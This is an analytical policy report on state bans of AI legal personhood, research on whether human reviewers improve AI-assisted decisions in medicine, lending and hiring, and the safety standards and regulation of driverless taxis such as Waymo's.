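### Would personality dehumanise the law?

Eidenmüller also argues that laws express what people believe it means to be human, as human rights and the disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage show. He says that letting machines own property and make contracts would "dehumanise humans", even if the machines were smarter than people.

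Advances in AI can't refute Eidenmüller's argument, but legal personality can include some rights and leave out others. Granting a right to vote or to free speech expresses much more respect for the holder than granting a right to enforce a contract for computing power. Corporations have had similar contract rights for centuries, and the law hasn't treated people as less human as a result. The argument is therefore stronger against treating robots as citizens than against the limited rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

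Even limited rights could change how people live. If AI systems owned most land and companies, people might depend on them for homes and jobs. Someone who values human self-government could object to that even if everyone were richer. This objection is a humanistic constraint, which a welfarist would accept only if the dependence made people unhappy.

### State bans on AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. One of its supporters, Tammy Nichols, said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." North Dakota followed in April 2023 and Utah in 2024. The North Dakota sponsor wanted to protect human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to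 Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as the fourth, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the state's ban as a bill in June.

Utah's law forbids any government body to grant or recognise personhood in AI. ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* shows that the ban also covers land, plants, animals and the weather. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied this list. The Washington bill followed a vote in Everett to give a river legal rights, so its sponsor was more concerned with the environment than with AI.

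Other bills deal with AI directly. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The Ohio bill would bar AI systems from personhood and declare them "nonsentient". It is listed as in committee (LegiList's *HB 469*, 2025). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that humans differ from machines because humans are made in the image of God. He also wants courts to blame "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

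Claggett is right that a company might use an AI agent to avoid liability, but a legislature could prevent this by keeping the company liable alongside the agent. Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI goes further. It rules out the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but seems to leave room for law-following AI, which doesn't need personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin also state that AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. That would prevent a victim from claiming against an agent's own fund, although a state could still require companies to use agents that follow the law.

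Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, complains in The Regulatory Review that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years. He would accept a ban that lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Legislators can already repeal a ban, so bans are less permanent than Rost suggests, but an expiry date would force legislators to look at the evidence again.

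While Utah's law stands, the state's courts cannot recognise an AI as a person, even if the evidence changes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged the law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026. If the group wins, Utah's judges could again decide which non-humans count as legal persons.

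## Whether human oversight makes decisions better

Few laws so far impose duties on AI systems themselves. More often, lawmakers put a person in charge of the system, as in Article 14 of the AI Act, expecting that person to catch its mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, court rulings and software manuals, and concluded that the evidence mostly contradicts this expectation.

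Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green points out that an agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" every time. Officials who have real discretion often use it badly. None of the documents defines "meaningful", although they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the evidence. Most high-stakes systems already leave people free to disagree, and training reduces people's reliance on the machine but doesn't eliminate it.

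### How reviewers fail

The automation bias that Article 14 warns about affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

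Reviewers also stop paying attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because the person watching it sees fewer faults. Employers also tend to install a machine because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. They may also give the staff too little time. A bank employee who had to review a thousand refused loans in four hours would have about 14 seconds for each.

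Other reviewers trust the machine too little. A bail reform in Kentucky gave judges recommendations based on a risk score. Research summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that judges overrode these with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists, an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of them, but giving them its advice did not improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that they gave the advice too little weight.

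The reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

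Elish also applies the idea to the safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

### People and AI together

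*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to compare people working with AI to each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI identified 73%, and together they identified 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues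 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and found similar results across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The results varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use.

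For a lawmaker, the answer therefore depends on what human review is compared with. AI with a human reviewer will usually do better than no AI at all, but adding a reviewer to a good AI system will often make the results worse.

### Trials with doctors

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4, a 2023 model. The doctors with access scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

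A better way of working together closed most of that gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 doctors in the trial scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming an opinion and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers.

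*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested how doctors perform when AI advice is wrong. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

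Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought the sources did not support the AI's answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought the sources did. The 35% figure is based on just 23 decisions, but it suggests that citations, which should help people check an AI, can also make its mistakes more convincing.

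Live consultations may carry a similar risk. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to 260 simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with AI help and 62% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 56% of the doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis, as did 39% of those who did not. The study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. Doctors who agree with a mistaken AI have not always been misled by it, since some reach the same wrong diagnosis without seeing its suggestion.

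These trials used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer has less to correct.

### Hiring and lending

Reviewers are also supposed to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between paired applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that favoured men and Germans.

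The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women. The professionals also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

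That payment rule matters because it gave nobody a financial reason to resist discriminatory advice. It may also be realistic, since participants said in interviews afterwards that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In another experiment, which *BiasLab* (2026) cites, people chose equally across racial groups when they worked alone but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

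Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to oversight. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at an AI's list of candidates before searching for more themselves. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men contacted, so a score of 1 means equal treatment. The AI's top suggestions would have scored 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list scored 0.81, and those who used it scored 0.85.

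The recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The study measured gender balance rather than whether the candidates suited the job. Still, unlike many reviewers, the recruiters could search for candidates the AI had missed, were responsible for the final list, and could not see applicants' names or photos, which Jobindex hid.

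### When a reviewer reduces errors

Whether human review reduces errors depends on three numbers: the machine's error rate *m*, the share *c* of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share *s* of its correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*. Review reduces errors only if *mc*, the errors corrected, is larger than (1 − *m*)*s*, the errors added.

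Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong decisions but overturns 3% of its right ones. The table shows the results for software with different levels of accuracy, rounded to whole decisions.

| Software's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
| 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
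| 20 | 8 | 29 | 41 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She reduces errors when the software is wrong 10% of the time, makes no difference at 7% and increases them below that. In practice she would probably also correct a smaller share of the errors as the software improved, because people check a reliable machine less carefully.

Some errors do more harm than others, so a reviewer who stops disastrous mistakes can be valuable even if she misses small ones and increases the total number of errors. With 50 errors, review would still be worthwhile if the average error it corrected did about one and a half times as much harm as the average error it added.

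The same calculation can be applied to the real decisions that Chanda and colleagues report. Their counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, while the doctors' final answers were right in 608. If the doctors are treated as reviewers, they corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors and rejected 67 of its right answers. At those rates, review would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24% of the time, but it was wrong 12.5% of the time. Doctors who can examine a patient might do better than these doctors, who had only a written question.

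### Reasons other than accuracy

A supporter of strict control can accept all this and still want a person involved. In the row with 50 errors, review adds about nine wrong decisions per thousand. Someone who thinks applicants are owed a human decision could consider those extra errors acceptable, although the applicants affected might disagree.

Accountability is a weaker reason for human review than it first appears. Green argues that oversight rules let senior officials and software vendors shift blame to front-line staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If lawmakers want someone to answer for such mistakes, they would do better to name the official who chose the system and can withdraw it.

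The case for a right of appeal is stronger, because a person can consider facts that the software never had. In a trial at Georgia State University, advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students needed support, and researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions drew on information the algorithm lacked.

Appeals also direct the reviewer to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the bank's rejected applicants appeal and the software was wrong about 30 of them. The same reviewer would correct 12 errors and add about two. But people who don't know they can appeal, or don't have the time, don't benefit. Green objects that appeals leave the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

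Some people also consent to a decision only if a human makes it, though how many do so depends on the use. Research that Kaya and Bogers summarise found that job applicants thought AI screening of their CVs less fair than human screening, while employees thought AI performance ratings fairer than the average manager's. A welfarist should count these preferences too, since a patient who distrusts automated diagnosis may stay away from the clinic. Letting people choose a human decision would respect their preferences without imposing a reviewer on everyone.

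### Better ways to oversee

Institutions can check a system without checking every decision. If a bank's software is wrong 5% of the time, a careful review of 200 randomly chosen decisions each month should find about ten errors. Finding 20 would give the bank good reason to investigate. An independent auditor could do the same and compare the results for men and women. Utah plans to move its prescription pilot from full review to checks on a sample. Random checks do little for people whose cases aren't sampled, so they work best alongside a right of appeal.

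Organisations can also divide the work between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where each did different parts of a task, although such comparisons can't prove that the division caused the improvement. One proposal for radiology would let AI read the scans it can classify with high confidence and leave the rest to doctors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that sending only uncertain cases to a human could allow discrimination. A lender's staff might use these cases to reject minority applicants whom the software would have accepted. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing human overrides as well as the AI, and telling reviewers how their decisions turned out.

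Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained its advice, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which visual explanations did not stop biased advice from making clinicians less accurate. Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* began in January 2026. It is testing whether doctors accept fewer wrong answers when they see colour-coded signals of how confident to be in each one.

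Green would move the main safeguard to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. If the algorithm was untrustworthy or violated rights, the agency could not use it even with a human reviewer. This is stricter than the oversight rules he criticises. A welfarist can instead conclude from the same evidence that a system should work alone when it performs better that way.

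### What would settle it for a given use

A hospital or bank could find out whether its reviewers help by randomly assigning cases to the AI alone, to staff alone and to staff with the AI. The trial would need to keep the staff's usual workload and the AI's usual error rate. In many experiments, researchers plant far more errors than a good system makes, so the results show how people react to a mistake but not how much harm review prevents. The hospital would also need to track what happened to patients, because catching one fatal error may matter more than catching ten trivial ones.

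Where leaving the AI unsupervised would be too dangerous, a hospital could run it in the background and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. It would have to repeat the comparison after each major update, because a reviewer who improved the old version's decisions may make the new version's worse.

People who value oversight for accountability or appeal need different evidence. They need to know how many people appeal, how often appeals succeed when the decision was wrong, and whether the person named as responsible could have stopped the system. If human review adds errors, they also have to say how many are acceptable.

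## How safe a self-driving car must be before it is allowed

Driverless taxis provide unusually good evidence about what society gives up by requiring a given level of safety, because they have covered hundreds of millions of miles and American operators have to report their crashes. Lawmakers have three main options, which are to allow a car once it is slightly safer than human drivers, to keep it off the road until it is far safer, or to allow it only with a person inside who can take over.

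### RAND's argument for early admission

Much of the support for allowing driverless cars early comes from a computer model by RAND, an American non-profit research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver to waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the choice with two possible futures for the United States.

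| | Admit at 10% safer | Wait for 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users supply the assumptions, including how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly driverless cars spread and improve, whether owners can upgrade older driverless cars, and whether people travel more because of them. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions. Allowing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most.

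RAND argues that self-driving cars improve by driving, so allowing them early makes them safe sooner. In RAND's illustration, however, they reach the 90% safety mark only five years sooner. Most of the extra lives are probably saved because the cars start replacing human drivers 20 years earlier.

The long-run result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Extra travel could cancel a small safety advantage: if a car is 10% safer but people travel 11% further in it, it causes as many deaths as before. The model also leaves out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between the two. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

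### What has happened since 2017

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year RAND's early scenario begins. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%.

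The cars have therefore become safe much faster than in RAND's illustration, but have spread much more slowly. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars, while the United States has 298 million registered vehicles. The fleet drives less than 0.01% of American miles.

This history weakens the claim that cars must go on general sale before they can become safe. Waymo's cars improved in a small fleet that the company owned, partly under a Californian licensing system that admits cars in stages. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the current version requires a manufacturer to test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a service. But California let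 the cars drive among the public long before anyone could measure how often they seriously injured people, so it did not wait for near-perfection either.

The backlash Kalra feared came, but it stopped one company rather than the industry. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. A California State Assembly paper records that Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and service. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, while Waymo kept expanding.

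### How Waymo builds its benchmark

If 55 crashes are 95% of what human drivers would have had, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had three. Dividing 58 by 271.3 gives a benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.01 for Waymo. The company's researchers build the benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
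2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This matters because the human rate is 0.39 in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix.
4. They compare the result with every Waymo crash in which the police recorded a death or serious injury to anyone, whoever was at fault.

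Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, but outsiders can check much of the work because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash report. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Rogelberg also cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human-driven cars.

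The comparison with human drivers has gaps. When Waymo can't get the police report for a possible serious crash in time, it marks the severity as unknown. Counting one more serious crash would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. The researchers also do not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Newer cars explain little of the difference, however. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

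None of the cities in the data gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence of how well the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

### Serious crashes under each rule

Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, according to Waymo (2026), or about 208 million a year. The table applies the benchmark to that distance.

| Rule | Serious crashes a year |
|---|---|
| No driverless cars | 44 |
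| Early admission, if the car is only 10% safer | 40 |
| Early admission, if the car matches Waymo's record | 2 |
| Wait for 90% safer, until a car qualifies | 44 |
| Wait for 90% safer, once a car qualifies | 4 or fewer |
| Human monitor, if the company still operates | about 2, or fewer if monitors help |
| Human monitor, if the company stays away | 44 |

Keeping a car as safe as Waymo's off the roads for a year would cause about 42 extra serious crashes, while keeping out one that is only 10% safer than human drivers would cause about four. Requiring cars to be 90% safer therefore does little immediate harm when it excludes cars that are only slightly safer, and none when it promptly admits excellent ones. It harms safety most when it excludes a car that is, say, 80% safer, or when a good car takes years to prove itself. Supporters of early admission have to show that a slightly safer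 car would improve faster on public roads than in tests.

A monitor in a car like Waymo's can prevent at most two or three serious crashes a year over this distance. If the cost of monitors moved more than about 5% of the miles back to ordinary human drivers, serious crashes would increase even if every monitor were perfect. This assumes people would make the same journeys by car. If some took the bus instead, requiring monitors would do less harm.

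### What a safety record can prove

Three crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the usual statistical method for such small counts gives a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction. Waymo's cars are clearly much safer than the average driver on the roads in the sample, but a regulator who required a 90% reduction could not yet be sure that they qualified.

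Small improvements are even harder to prove. A car that was 10% safer than an average human driver would need to drive well over a billion miles before its record of serious crashes could reliably show the difference. A car that never had a serious crash could show that it was safer than average after about 14 million miles, but it would need about 14 billion to show that it was 99.9% safer. Waymo's fleet would take 67 years to drive that far at its current pace.

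Regulators cannot rely on crash records when they first admit a car. The average human driver has only about a 1% chance of a serious crash in 50,000 miles, so a clean record in one of California's test phases shows very little about a car's safety. Regulators also need evidence from simulations, track tests and the company's own safety analysis. The welfarist admission rule requires only that a car be expected to do less harm, without proof, but someone independent still has to check the company's estimate.

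Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show an effect on deaths, which are rarer than serious injuries. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives an American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, Waymo's distance would correspond to about three deaths, though the national figure includes freeways and country roads. A fleet no safer than average would have one death or none over that distance about 16% of the time by chance.

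Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that proving how reliably self-driving cars avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. If serious injuries fall, deaths probably fall too, but a car could prevent most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### How safe people want the cars to be

People say they want far more than a 10% improvement. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed 1,048 people in China and South Korea. Some were asked about a world of human drivers and others about a world of self-driving cars, and each person rated how acceptable a series of risks was, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. For the same share of each group to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be about five times as safe as human drivers,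 with roughly 80% fewer deaths.

These answers are a poor guide to what the law should require, because the standard people gave would also keep human drivers off the road. Half of the South Koreans surveyed would accept no more than about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the country's actual rate was more than eight times as high.

To explain the difference, the researchers asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, described as being as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because they feared it more. Trust can change with experience, so people may demand a smaller safety margin as the cars become familiar. Eidenmüller's reason for a higher bar, that society must put up with people but chooses to admit machines,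 would apply even if everybody trusted the cars.

Waymo's cars are about 19 times as safe as the benchmark on serious crashes, well beyond what the survey participants wanted. But in a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll cited by Rogelberg, 71% of Americans polled said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo began testing in Minneapolis in November 2025, with fewer than ten cars and a person behind the wheel of each. Minnesota had no specific rules for driverless cars. A state task force had recommended allowing them under new regulations, but in spring 2026 legislators disagreed about safety and the local economy and passed no law on driverless cars.

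In September 2026 four members of the city council proposed an ordinance that would put a human monitor in every driverless taxi. The monitor would need a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies would have to pay monitors at least the minimum wage and get a licence from the city. The rules would start in October 2027, which supporters said would give the city time to study the cars and adjust the requirements.

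Supporters of the Minneapolis proposal argued that monitors would keep passengers and other road users safe, but they stressed jobs at least as much. Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told MPR News (*As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026) that many drivers had put their whole lives into the work. Council member Jamal Osman said that drivers spend their earnings locally, whereas money spent on Waymo rides goes to Silicon Valley. Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban" and pointed to people who can't drive themselves. Other supporters of driverless taxis noted that the cars don't turn away disabled passengers, whereas some human drivers do.

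A committee approved Minneapolis's driverless vehicle ordinance by seven votes to four on 29 September, and the council passed it on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey, who wanted the state to regulate instead, vetoed it. His spokesperson had said he considered it "a back door ban" that would invite the state to override the city (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). On 15 October the council voted seven to five to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Council member Robin Wonsley promised another attempt. The same week, neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of safety, data-sharing and worker protection (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

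Minneapolis was not alone, since Boston councillors had proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in driverless vehicles.

The safety argument for monitors is weak where the cars already drive well, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for rare faults, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. If each monitor costs $20 an hour and a taxi averages ten miles an hour over a shift, including waiting, monitors for Waymo's whole fleet would cost about $416 million a year. If they prevented every serious crash, that would be around $180 million per serious crash. If they also prevented every other crash that hurt anyone, it would be about $3 million per crash.

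Much of this money would go to wages, so someone who mainly wants to protect jobs may see it as a benefit. But a monitor earning the minimum wage might earn less than she did as a driver, and she would spend her day watching a machine do her old job. A levy on each driverless ride could support drivers who lose work without requiring anyone to sit in the car. The safety argument for a monitor would be stronger in a Minneapolis winter, at least until Waymo had a record of driving in snow.

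### Blocked streets and closed freeways

A monitor might be more useful when a driverless car stops in the wrong place. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had failed, and the company had to suspend its service. Trevellyan (2026) reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that driverless taxis had also got in the way of emergency crews. If a taxi blocks the road and delays a fire engine, somebody may die without a crash appearing in Waymo's figures.

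Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically order a company's self-driving cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This remedy is cheaper than putting a person in every car. A company whose cars do not comply may lose its permit or have it restricted (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

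The department went further in November and banned Waymo from California freeways. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it later resumed the service. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

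On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Its spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, but it paused freeway rides in every other market too. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it resumes driverless freeway trips. Meanwhile, Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

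The department had reason to impose the ban, even though the mistakes injured nobody and Waymo's 95% figure suggests that its cars are very safe. That figure excludes freeways, where the company has driven too little for a statistical comparison. Thousands of cars with the same software may also all misread the same road closure, whereas one person's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Road workers should be protected before a death shows up in the statistics.

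The restriction was also narrow, requiring a person to be present only where the evidence for the taxis' safety was weak. Waymo's taxis could still use ordinary streets without one, where the evidence is strong. A welfarist could accept this more easily than a rule requiring a monitor in every taxi.

### The British standard

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act does not express either aim as a percentage.

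A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these impaired or distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles but cause 35% of serious crashes. The others cause 65% of the crashes over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 32% below the average. Over the distance in the table, the British standard would allow about 30 serious crashes a year. That is stricter than RAND's 10% but much less strict than 90%.

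Official statistics do not record how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted, and Waymo gives this as a reason for not comparing its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers. British regulators will therefore have to judge how a car behaves as well as how often it crashes. A careful driver does not enter a closed construction site, so a car that does so falls short of the standard even if it hits nobody. A rule based only on crash rates could miss the problem until someone was hurt.

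The standard also carries the risk that Wagner sees in judging self-driving cars one accident at a time. If regulators required a car to match a careful driver in every situation, they could keep a life-saving car off the road because of a few rare lapses. The Act's second aim is safer roads overall, which gives regulators a reason to weigh such lapses against the crashes the car prevents.

### What would settle it

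More driving will show whether fewer serious injuries also mean fewer deaths, but only if companies publish the right data. American rules require them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, recommend that all developers release detailed mileage and give independent researchers access to data. They knew of no other company that had published the data needed to calculate a crash rate. Regulators could require these disclosures as a condition of a permit, since Waymo's record is no evidence that a competitor's cars are safe.

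They also need to record problems that crash statistics leave out, such as minutes of delay to ambulances and entries into closed roads. They need the same figures for human drivers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether driverless cars do worse or only attract more attention.

RAND's central assumption, that self-driving cars become safer by driving on public roads, can also be tested. If a company's crash rate falls quickly as its cars cover more public miles, allowing them early saves lives later as well as now. If the improvement comes mainly from simulation and supervised tests, waiting leads to fewer additional deaths than RAND supposed.

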